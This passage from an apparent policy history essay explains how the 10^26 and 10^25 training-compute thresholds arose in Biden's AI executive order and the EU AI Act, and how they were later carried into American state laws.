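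Chilson also objected that the president was making a decision that belonged to Congress, which was then considering 78 bills on AI. That is a fair political complaint, but its legal merit depends on whether Congress had already granted the power in section 705. Mehra believed that the order as a whole stretched the Act too far, but wrote that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from that section. No court settled the question. Nobody had sued by the time Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024, and Trump revoked the order the following January.

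The dispute was over whether the Defense Production Act could support even a reporting duty. The law is therefore a good explanation for why there was no licensing requirement. It doesn't explain why the threshold was 10^26 operations, because the government could have used section 705 to demand reports at 10^25, at 10^27, or from every AI company in the country.

### The precedent of the chip controls

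By the time of the order, the Commerce Department had spent a year enforcing thresholds based on computing performance. Its Bureau of Industry and Security set them in October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China. The bureau also conducted the industry surveys under section 705, so it had experience both in setting thresholds in operations per second and in requiring information from companies.

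The bureau's score for a chip, its speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation, had to work for many kinds of hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains detailed instructions for calculating it:

- Integer and floating-point operations both count, along with several less common kinds.
- The speed is the highest theoretically possible, with every part of the chip working at once.
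- If the manufacturer advertises a figure in a manual or brochure, the highest advertised figure applies.
- If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score applies.

The bureau could apply these rules without running a chip or asking what the buyer wanted it for. When companies asked how the bureau had defined AI, Kendler (2022) answered in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls depended on technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

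The bureau's definition of a supercomputer, which KPMG (2022) quotes, is close to the order's definition of a large computing cluster.

| | Chip controls, October 2022 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | "maximum theoretical compute capacity" of 10^17 operations per second at 64 bits | "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second, at any number of bits |
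| Location | within 41,600 cubic feet | in a single data centre |
| Connections | 600 gigabytes per second between chips (in the rule for chips) | over 100 gigabits per second between machines |
| Consequence | licence needed for exports to China | report to the Commerce Department |

Both definitions combine peak speed with physical closeness, and they describe peak speed in nearly identical words. This makes it more likely that somebody who knew the chip controls worked on the order's threshold for clusters.

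A computer that performs 10^17 operations a second on 64-bit numbers would perform roughly 4 × 10^17 on 16-bit numbers, if its speed rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter. The order's threshold is 250 times that figure. The two connection speeds differ by a factor of 48 and apply to different links. The drafters seem to have reused the form of the definition and chosen new numbers.

The precedent fits the order's threshold for models less well. A chip's speed is printed on its data sheet, but a developer has to calculate the total compute for a training run. The 2022 rule also sets no limit on total training compute, so the drafters must have taken that idea from somewhere else. The bureau's method for setting its thresholds would not have led to 10^26 either. Kendler said the rules applied to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today", and Nvidia's A100 was only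 just above the chip threshold. The same method would have put the threshold for models just below GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The chip controls probably did influence the procedure for changing the threshold. On October 17, 2023, thirteen days before Biden signed the order, the administration announced revised controls, according to Mintz's *AI and Chips* (2023). Export Compliance Daily reported the bureau's explanation that some chips below its 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI. The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which relates a chip's computing speed to its size. Officials had just found that a fixed technical threshold could need revising within a year, which would have been a good reason to make 10^26 temporary and tell the Secretary of Commerce to keep updating it.

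### The alternatives in 2023

The White House had used a different test three months earlier. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Their promises included testing models for dangers before release and protecting model weights. Promises about particular models applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 was one of the examples of that frontier.

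The wording "overall more powerful" works for a promise, because each company can decide in good faith whether its new model qualifies, and it keeps up with progress without amendment. It would have worked badly as a condition for a legal duty with prison as a possible penalty, because there was no agreed scale for it, a company could not be sure of the answer before training its model, and the frontier would move whenever a competitor released something better. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP targets nearly the same models, those beyond GPT-4, and a company can check it with arithmetic.

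Heim and Koessler later compared eleven possible measures and rated each on seven features. This table shows six of the measures and five of the features.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Verifiable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
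| Training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute gets only a middling score for its correlation with risk, but it is the only one of these measures with the top score on every other criterion. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended compute largely because regulators can use it.

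They wrote their paper in 2024, after the order and the EU agreement, so it can't have been a source for either. They had ties to earlier supporters of the idea. Both worked at GovAI, as did Anderljung, whom they thank for comments. The ratings, which they call a "first-pass ranking", are their own judgement. However, some of their main arguments had appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* before the order.

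Capability tests were the strongest alternative to a compute threshold, since they come closest to measuring the danger itself. But Heim and Koessler date the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities to 2023, and the order had to direct NIST to write guidance on testing because none existed. It is also very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them. Above all, a test requires a model, and the drafters wanted companies to report training they were still planning.

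**Parameters** are easy to count, but some designs have many more parameters without being more capable, and a developer can remove parameters from a finished model with little loss of capability. Heim and Koessler argue that compute already largely reflects the parameter count, since a larger model takes more operations to train.

**The number of users** is a reasonable guide to how many people an accident might affect. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it this way, placing special duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. But regulators can't use it before a model is released, and it would miss a dangerous model stolen from the developer's computers.

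**Cost** is not among the eleven measures because Heim and Koessler treat the link with cost as one of the advantages of compute. A threshold in dollars would have excluded small developers directly, but companies and officials could have disputed what a run cost, since published estimates for a single run of 10^26 operations vary by a factor of about four. A dollar threshold would also have allowed more compute each year as prices fell.

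Compute was easier to use than any of these, though not as easy as its supporters sometimes suggested. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there was no standard way to measure it. They objected to the EU's decision to count fine-tuning, which other companies may do many times to the same model. They considered the details unimportant because the compute of the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a difference of a few percent would rarely decide whether a model crossed the threshold.

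The need to act quickly also favoured compute. Because the order included provisional figures, the Commerce Department could meet its 90-day deadline without first defining a dangerous model. Companies had to report by the end of January 2024, according to the department's social media posts cited by Bullock and colleagues.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research division. In a July 2024 paper she argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to an Associated Press article published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024). Hooker had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, so by 2024 the group that published the number did not all support it.

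Heim and Koessler concede much of her case. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked only through a chain of imperfect correlations, from training performance to abilities to harm. But they argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites, beginning a full assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

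Using the threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models that exceed it. Under the US order, the developer of such a model would have had to send the government some reports, which is a small burden. The filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no closer look. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but the US order's provisional rules could not cover one unless it was a large biological model.

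Others quoted in the article held views between these two. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order but was already becoming obsolete, as developers did more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said it was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". The article misreported the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the order's speed threshold for clusters.

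Critics were making much the same case in 2026, with more examples. In *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to designs that need fewer operations for similar results and to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also worry that companies might stop training just below a threshold and release a less reliable model. But they accept that companies need a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed a California law that uses 10^26, calling the number "an acceptable starting point" while warning that some powerful models might escape it.

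The next US order on advanced models relied on capability tests. In June 2026 Trump told security agencies to develop a classified process that would identify "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government would then ask companies for up to 30 days of access to a model before its wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out licensing, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Agencies had two months to define the category in secret and had to consider only one kind of danger. No company could break the law by misjudging whether its model was covered. Biden's drafters had wanted a binding duty that covered several dangers and applied to models still in training, and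 compute was much easier to use for that.

### How little convenience explains the number

None of these advantages depends on the exponent, any more than the legal power does.

The Commerce Department's workload is the most likely exception, since a lower threshold covers more companies, but even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered few in the order's first year. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25. They listed three more that outsiders estimated to be above it, and thought there might be a handful of others.

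The comparison with the EU also counts against an administrative origin for the number. Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, because a more burdensome duty should fall on fewer developers. But the lighter American duty has the higher threshold. If US and EU policymakers had both set their thresholds by weighing the burden of the duty, the EU's would probably have been higher.

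Convenience explains why the number is round, and it may explain why officials were content with a rough figure that they could replace later. The July 2023 commitments give some reason to expect a threshold above GPT-4, because companies had just made promises about models beyond the frontier. Any threshold above about 3 × 10^25 would fit that expectation. The need for a workable rule explains well why the drafters measured compute and required only reports, but they must have had some other reason for choosing 10^26.

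## How 10^25 entered the EU AI Act

Compute apparently entered the EU negotiations only in October 2023, two and a half years after the Commission proposed the law. Negotiators started with the US threshold of 10^26 operations. Spain, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, proposed it to the other member governments on November 28, four weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. By December 7, the draft threshold was 10^25.

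### Rules with no test of size

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI systems according to their use, much as EU product safety law regulates goods. According to Kutterer (2024), *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a company that supplied a pre-trained model to others would only have had to cooperate with them, as appropriate, so that they could comply. The Commission had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images. Because the proposal tied risk to use, regulators had no reason to ask how much computation had gone into a model.

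The Council's position shifted as its presidency rotated. Slovenia left general-purpose AI out of the law in November 2021, and France added a section on it in the first half of 2022. In December 2022, under the Czech Presidency, the member governments agreed to extend some of the duties for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, they left the Commission to adapt the details later by implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member governments. Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

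OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before that agreement. Parliament was working more slowly, so it had time to respond. Two committees agreed on new duties for foundation models in May 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), and the full Parliament adopted its position on June 14. Developers would have to design, test and analyse these models to certain standards, regardless of how customers used them. Parliament defined a foundation model by the breadth of its training data and of the tasks it could be adapted to, so a small company's model would have faced the same requirements as GPT-4. None of the three institutions had yet proposed to sort models by training compute.

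### A compute test without a number

On October 17, thirteen days before the US order, the Spanish Presidency sent the member governments' ambassadors a paper of possible compromises, the first of several versions of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) from that autumn. The Council had marked it for limited circulation, but Euractiv, a Brussels news site, saw a copy and reported on it. The Presidency wanted to divide the rules into three parts:

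- Developers of all foundation models would evaluate and document them, and give information to the companies that built on them.
- Developers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to let approved outsiders try to make the models misbehave, assess and reduce risks, and submit to independent audits.
- Companies whose general-purpose systems were in wide use would have similar duties. The Presidency suggested 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users as the test, with both figures still in brackets.

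The compute test applied to the middle group. The Presidency described very capable models as those that went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Because such capabilities could not be predicted or measured, it wrote, researchers had "identified proxies such as the amount of compute used for the training". It suggested setting the threshold at the compute expected to be used to train the best models due in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would cover the leading models when it came into force.

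The Presidency did not turn this into a figure, but the estimates available at the time allow it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If the compute of the largest models grew fourfold a year, the best model released t years after GPT-4 would take

C = 2.1 × 10^25 × 4^t

operations. That is 8.4 × 10^25 for March 2024 and 3.4 × 10^26 for March 2025, and the only power of ten in this range is 10^26. Anyone applying the Presidency's formula in October would probably have arrived at 10^26 without help from Washington. The Spanish officials were aiming at the same models as the order's drafters, the generation after GPT-4.

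The Presidency attributed the compute measure to "very recent research" without naming any. It added that the calculations covered only large language models, depended on several factors and would go out of date as models became more efficient. The closest published match is *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July, which had made a similar case for using compute as a measure and had suggested considering a threshold above the compute used to train any existing model. But officials in Madrid or Brussels could also have known that the White House was planning a compute threshold of some kind, because Semafor had reported the plan in September.

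The paper discussed two alternatives to compute. One was the amount of training data, which some researchers expected to be a more stable measure. The other was the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on a model. Counting these would have required companies to declare the underlying model when they registered each application. The second alternative is closer to the Act's original logic, which based risk on use, but it can't identify a dangerous model before other companies have adopted it.

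It was already clear in October how the threshold would operate. A developer whose model reached it would have to notify a new AI Office, and could then argue that the model was not very capable. The Office could also designate a model below the threshold if scientists raised concerns about it. The US order had none of these features. They resemble those of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, under which a company that meets certain figures must notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption that the law applies to it. That law's user figures are 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, the same ones that the Presidency put in brackets. Kutterer also sees elements of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in the final agreement.

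### The dispute over regulating models at all

An agreement on tiers seemed close when the three institutions met for the fourth trilogue on October 24. Parliament gave up its plan for identical rules for all foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (late November 2023). Stricter duties would fall mainly on the leading AI companies, most of them outside Europe. But the negotiators had not decided how to identify "high-impact" models, the term that had replaced "very capable", as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted.

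The Presidency circulated draft duties for foundation models on November 5, 2023, and proposed two days later that the Commission alone should supervise these models. Developers of high-impact models would have to run adversarial evaluations, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). On November 8, the offices of Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiators, sent colleagues a reply with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv reported.

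France and Germany then withdrew their support for binding rules on models, arguing that the rules would hurt European developers such as Mistral. At a meeting on November 10, Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, said a few days later that when he left the room he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

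Italy joined France and Germany in a common position. The three governments held that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, so codes of conduct were enough for foundation models (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*). They proposed no penalties at first, with sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong, according to a Euractiv extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

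This was an argument against regulating models at any threshold. None of the three governments is on record as proposing a different number. They objected strongly to a tier that would have included no European model, but the Presidency's plan also put lighter duties on every foundation model, and a company like Mistral hoped to build much larger models. At Clark's prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, or $10 million with his allowance for technical problems, which a well-funded European start-up could afford.

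The Commission tried to break the deadlock on November 19 with a compromise that kept the tiers but relied on codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Parliament's negotiators accepted the idea of a code at a meeting on November 27, but insisted on binding rules for those models, covering cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and compliance with standards. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported their terms. The Presidency circulated a new draft on November 28.

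### The draft with 10^26

In the November 28 version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Presidency proposed that a model be presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations. This was the first figure for training compute in the Council's papers. The figure may have come from the Commission, whose own text had circulated nine days earlier. Kutterer writes that a non-public Commission document guided the final agreement.

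The number alone would be weak evidence that the Presidency borrowed from Biden's order, because the Presidency's October formula also leads to 10^26. The draft's definition of a floating-point operation is much stronger evidence. It begins "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and all 35 words are identical to the definition in Biden's order.

Two drafters might both have copied a description of floating-point numbers from some reference work, but they are unlikely to have both added "or assignment", words that don't belong in a count of training compute. Somebody who worked on the EU text must have had the order, or a document that quoted it. The definition is still in the AI Act, so EU law contains an American drafting mistake that the US has repealed. The shared definition also makes it very likely that 10^26 came from the order, because *Frontier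 AI Regulation* had the number but not the definition.

The US executive order was the only option for Spanish officials looking for a law to copy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study of both systems, calls it "the first living example of a compute threshold".

The Presidency did not adopt the rest of the American scheme. It kept the right to contest the presumption, in language that closely follows the Digital Markets Act. Both texts let a company offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," the law should not apply to it. The Presidency also kept the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, using parameters or data, training cost, and benchmarks. The duties, which included assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, were also European in origin.

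The draft's other threshold was 10,000 registered business users in the EU, at which a model would be presumed to have a significant effect on the European market. Either presumption was enough to put a model in the upper tier, so a widely used model could qualify with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days

The ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate for the Presidency on December 1, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France was still asking for "regulated self-regulation" in the ambassadors' talks before the final trilogue, though others were more flexible. The final trilogue began at three in the afternoon on December 6, and the negotiators had settled the rules on general-purpose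 models by the time they broke off at one o'clock the next day.

The Presidency distributed the compromise text on December 7, and the French news site Contexte published a leaked copy, which Kutterer analysed. The text set the threshold at 10^25. Euractiv had seen the same figure, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The negotiators had therefore lowered the number within nine days, either shortly before the meeting or during it.

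Comparing the texts is more informative than anything the participants have said about it. Several other provisions changed along with the number.

| | October 17 | November 28 | December agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the upper tier | Those beyond the current state of the art | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| Compute threshold | Level expected of the best models of 2024/25 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
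| 10,000 business users | Puts a system in a separate tier | Enough to put a model in the upper tier | One factor the Commission may consider |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only |
| Way of changing the threshold | Implementing act | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The definition of the upper tier changed before the threshold did. In October it covered models better than any then available, but by November it covered models as good as the best then available, which included GPT-4. The 10^26 threshold still fitted the October definition. A model like GPT-4 would have met the new definition of high-impact capabilities without being presumed to have them, because its training compute was nearly a factor of five below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 removed this mismatch.

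The change to the user test offers another reason for the lower threshold. Under the November draft, GPT-4 would probably have entered the upper tier through its users, because OpenAI sold access to developers all over Europe and the test required only 10,000 registered business users. In the December text, the number of business users no longer put a model in the tier automatically. That left compute as the only automatic test, and no model on the market would have met a threshold of 10^26.

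The negotiators narrowed the duty to evaluate models in the same days. In November, every developer of a general-purpose model would have had to evaluate it by standard methods, but by December only developers in the upper tier would. If the negotiators had done this but kept the threshold at 10^26, nobody would have had to evaluate anything until a larger model appeared. On November 27, Parliament had asked for binding rules on testing, so it could hardly have accepted that.

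The most likely explanation is therefore a trade. The governments that wanted lighter rules got relief for nearly all developers, and Parliament got a lower threshold, so that the strict rules applied to at least one real product from the start. Agence Europe judged at the time that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed, despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy. However, the trade is inferred from the drafts. The changes could have been separate concessions that happened to fall in the same week, or Commission officials could have corrected the number on technical grounds after someone compared it with GPT-4.

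Parliament also won on the procedure for changing the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which either Parliament or the Council can block. In its November note, the Presidency had told governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts, which give member states more control, but might have to concede delegated acts in some cases. The choice of procedure comes from an old dispute, unrelated to compute, between EU institutions over secondary legislation.

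### The reasons officials gave

After the deal, journalists asked Commission officials why they had chosen 10^25. One said that, on the information available, this threshold could capture the frontier models of the time, and that much of the scientific literature gave similar figures for the most modern models (*EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*). The official would not confirm that it captured GPT-4 or Google's new Gemini model, because the companies would have to calculate their own training compute. Officials also denied writing the rules with particular companies in mind and said the threshold could change.

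The Commission went further in its published questions and answers on the Act, naming GPT-4 as a model above the threshold and Gemini as a likely one. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on how much the Commission knew. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute. Google announced Gemini only on December 6, the day the final trilogue began, so nobody on the European side can have calculated the threshold from it. They could have relied on public estimates for GPT-4, which were a little over twice 10^25.

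Outsiders almost immediately understood the number in the same way. On December 10 the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the threshold (Hacker (2023), *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*). By March 2024 this was the accepted view, according to *What's a FLOP?*, a guide for data protection officers (Moloney and Browne (2024)).

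The officials justified 10^25 by its position relative to the models on the market. They did not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations, or that a model at 5 × 10^24 is safe. The American threshold has the same basis. Both sets of drafters looked at the compute used to train the largest known models and chose a number near it, with the US threshold above those models and the EU threshold below them.

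Hacker thought the EU threshold should have been lower still, and he wanted the Commission to use its new power to reduce it to 10^24. He argued that models trained with 10^24 operations, which he said included GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that companies could not be left to handle alone. With the threshold at 10^25, most of the powerful models in use would only have to meet what he called "toothless" minimum rules on transparency and copyright.

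Hacker's main evidence was a recent analysis by The Future Society, a think tank that had argued for tiers. He reported its finding that compliance would cost roughly 1 percent of total development costs, even for models of 10^24 operations. If the estimate is right, it answers the claim that strict duties would crush smaller developers, but it doesn't show that such models are dangerous enough to need the duties. Hacker asserted the danger more than he demonstrated it. He went further on openly released models, recommending a ban on publishing the weights of highly capable ones from about 10^23 operations, because users can easily strip out the safety measures after downloading a model.

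No negotiator adopted either of Hacker's numbers. They are useful mainly for showing where one expert, in the week of the deal, might have set a threshold based on risk. It would have been a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

### Lobbying and outside advice

Companies opposed a compute threshold but failed to prevent it. Google (2023) responded to the October tiers in a paper that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later published. It called thresholds based on computing power, training data or number of users unsuitable. It wanted to limit the rules to general-purpose systems used in high-risk applications, and proposed a code of practice, drawn up with industry and experts, for the most advanced models. The negotiators rejected the advice on thresholds but adopted codes of practice. That can't be credited mainly to Google, since France, Germany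 and Italy also wanted codes.

European AI firms and associations also responded to the October plan in a joint statement published by the French association Hub France IA (2023). The statement described the middle tier as defined by computing power "measured in FLOPS (floating point operations per second)", which is a speed, but the Presidency meant a total number of operations. Kutterer made the same mistake in a footnote to her analysis of the December text. Neither mistake affected the law, because the Presidency had correctly defined the unit as an operation. But if well-informed people in Brussels were unsure whether the threshold was a speed or a quantity, there was probably little public argument about whether it should be 10^25 or 10^26.

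Groups concerned with extreme risks supported a compute threshold. RCG, a science-policy organisation that works on dangers from advanced AI, wrote a position paper for the trilogue that included draft text for the law. The paper proposed defining a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model whose training compute exceeded a threshold, which a benchmarking authority would set. This was close to the Presidency's October approach, which also left the figure for later. The paper may have encouraged the choice of metric, but it can't be the source of the 10^25 figure.

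The compute figure had been in the Spanish Presidency's draft for three days when, on December 1, with the talks stalled, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, summarised the positions and proposed a compromise. By its account, the Commission and the Presidency both wanted two tiers, Parliament insisted on requirements, and France, Germany and Italy advocated "mandatory self-regulation". The company Mistral had complained loudly about the burden of compliance. The disagreement Stanford CRFM described was over whether there should be requirements and for whom.

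Some later writers attribute the outcome mainly to lobbying. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, asks why EU lawmakers resisted American technology companies until June 2023 and then gave way in December. Wang argues that smaller European firms, above all Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, had advantages over Google and Microsoft. The European firms could reach negotiators through their own governments, officials trusted their technical information more, and their appeals to European technological independence matched what officials already wanted.

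This explains the turn from uniform rules to tiers better than it explains the threshold. A company that expected to grow would have wanted a high threshold, but the threshold fell by a factor of ten at the last moment. The European firms could still accept 10^25, because none of them had a model that large, and they gained a good deal from other changes. They no longer had to evaluate smaller models by standard methods. Developers who published their models openly, as Mistral did, were also exempt from most of the remaining duties, unless a model posed systemic risk.

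Accounts also disagree on who thought of the tiers. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) credits the Commission with first proposing them and describes the result as a compromise between the three opposing governments and Parliament. The Presidency, which issued the October text, said only that it had been prepared "at technical level", meaning by officials of the institutions. Commission staff take part in that work and usually have more technical knowledge than a rotating presidency, so the Commission may well have written the compute test that Spain presented. If so, the officials who explained 10^25 to journalists in December may also have proposed 10^26 in November.

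### How the European number relates to the American one

The EU borrowed only part of its threshold from Biden's order. European drafters copied a definition from the order and started with its number, 10^26, before lowering it to 10^25. But the Presidency had proposed training compute as the metric, with a presumption that companies could contest, before the order existed. The EU and Washington probably both took that idea from research in 2023.

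The negotiators probably did not arrive at 10^25 independently of the American figure, because the threshold in the drafts began at 10^26 and came down. They could in principle have chosen it independently, since 10^25 is the obvious round number just below GPT-4's training compute. The Europeans did decide for themselves that the strictest rules should apply to models already on sale.

That aim suited the AI Act, which grew out of product safety rules and applies to models that companies put on the European market. A top tier with no products in it would have looked like a failure, particularly to members of Parliament who had first wanted rules for every foundation model. The US order used a defence law to demand information, and its drafters wanted to hear about training that companies were still planning. GPT-4 had already been tested and released, so a report on it would have given the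 government little it could act on.

A lower threshold was also easier to justify in the EU because companies could contest the presumption, which they could not do under the US order. But their ability to do so is too limited to fully make up for the heavier duties the EU imposed at a threshold ten times lower.

The Presidency's October plan to aim at the best models of 2024 and 2025 would probably have worked with the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply a year after the Act came into force, which turned out to be August 2025. xAI had released Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26, six months earlier, so the EU would have had at least one model in its upper tier on the day the rules began. But in December 2023, negotiators would have had to defend a law whose strictest rules did not yet apply to ChatGPT.

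## What later laws did with the two numbers

By the time Trump revoked the order in January 2025, American officials and legislators had copied 10^26 into several other proposals, and two states have since made it law. The EU's 10^25 threshold remains in force unchanged. Dozens of models have exceeded it, and EU governments have argued over whether to raise it.

### 10^26 in American rules and bills

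The order's drafters had expected the Commerce Department to replace their number. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The proposal raised the minimum connection speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and specified that a cluster's rated speed excludes the extra speed chips gain by skipping zeros. The bureau asked for public comment on the thresholds but proposed no new one for models. The rule took both its legal basis and its starting figure from the order, so it is weak evidence that anyone had reassessed 10^26.

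In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed federal oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the models were broadly capable or meant for fields such as bioengineering. The senators described the figure as an initial threshold.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, followed the order most clearly. It covered models trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...", the order's exact wording. Its definition of a computing cluster also repeated the order's thresholds of 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations per second.

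Wiener first tried to allow for better algorithms by also covering smaller models that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. Developers would have had to guess a model's performance before training it, and small companies feared that the bill would eventually reach them. Wiener dropped the clause and added a cost test, so that a model counted only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

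In 2024 the two tests described nearly the same models, because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. They would have drifted apart. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Scharre assumed, then t years later $100 million buys about

10^26 × 2^(t/2.1) operations,

or 2.7 × 10^26 after three years. The cost test would have raised the effective threshold every year without any action by the legislature. The bill also allowed a state agency to redefine the compute threshold from 2027.

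Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Like Hooker's, his objection was to the type of threshold, so it would have applied whatever number the bill used.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration used 10^26 for a third kind of duty when it published a framework for exports of AI chips and models. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the framework placed requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 FLOP in order to keep the lead in AI with the US and its allies. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to many countries. That aim is a reason to control the most advanced models, but several thresholds would have served it. The Bureau of Industry and Security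 wrote the framework and evidently reused the figure from the reporting rule it had proposed four months earlier.

The bureau added one new feature, an exemption for models whose weights anyone could download and for any unpublished model weaker than the best of these. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer published a larger model.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty and removed the basis for the proposed rule. In May his administration announced that it would not enforce the export framework either. After that, whether the 10^26 threshold would have a place in US law depended on the states.

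Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how California should regulate frontier models. In June 2025 they reported that compute thresholds were useful but worked best alongside other measures. On September 29, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model using the same twelve words from the order. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, which Section 4.2 of the order had left unclear.

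Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. Senate Bill 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom accepted the same number in the second bill, which suggests that he had cared more about how heavy the duties were than about the compute threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definition needs updating, but only the legislature can change it.

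New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", the Commerce Department's phrase from 2024, and included a $100 million cost test like the one in Wiener's vetoed bill. The drafters had apparently taken their text from documents derived from the order. They also covered models that a developer makes by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation costs more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to the California law.

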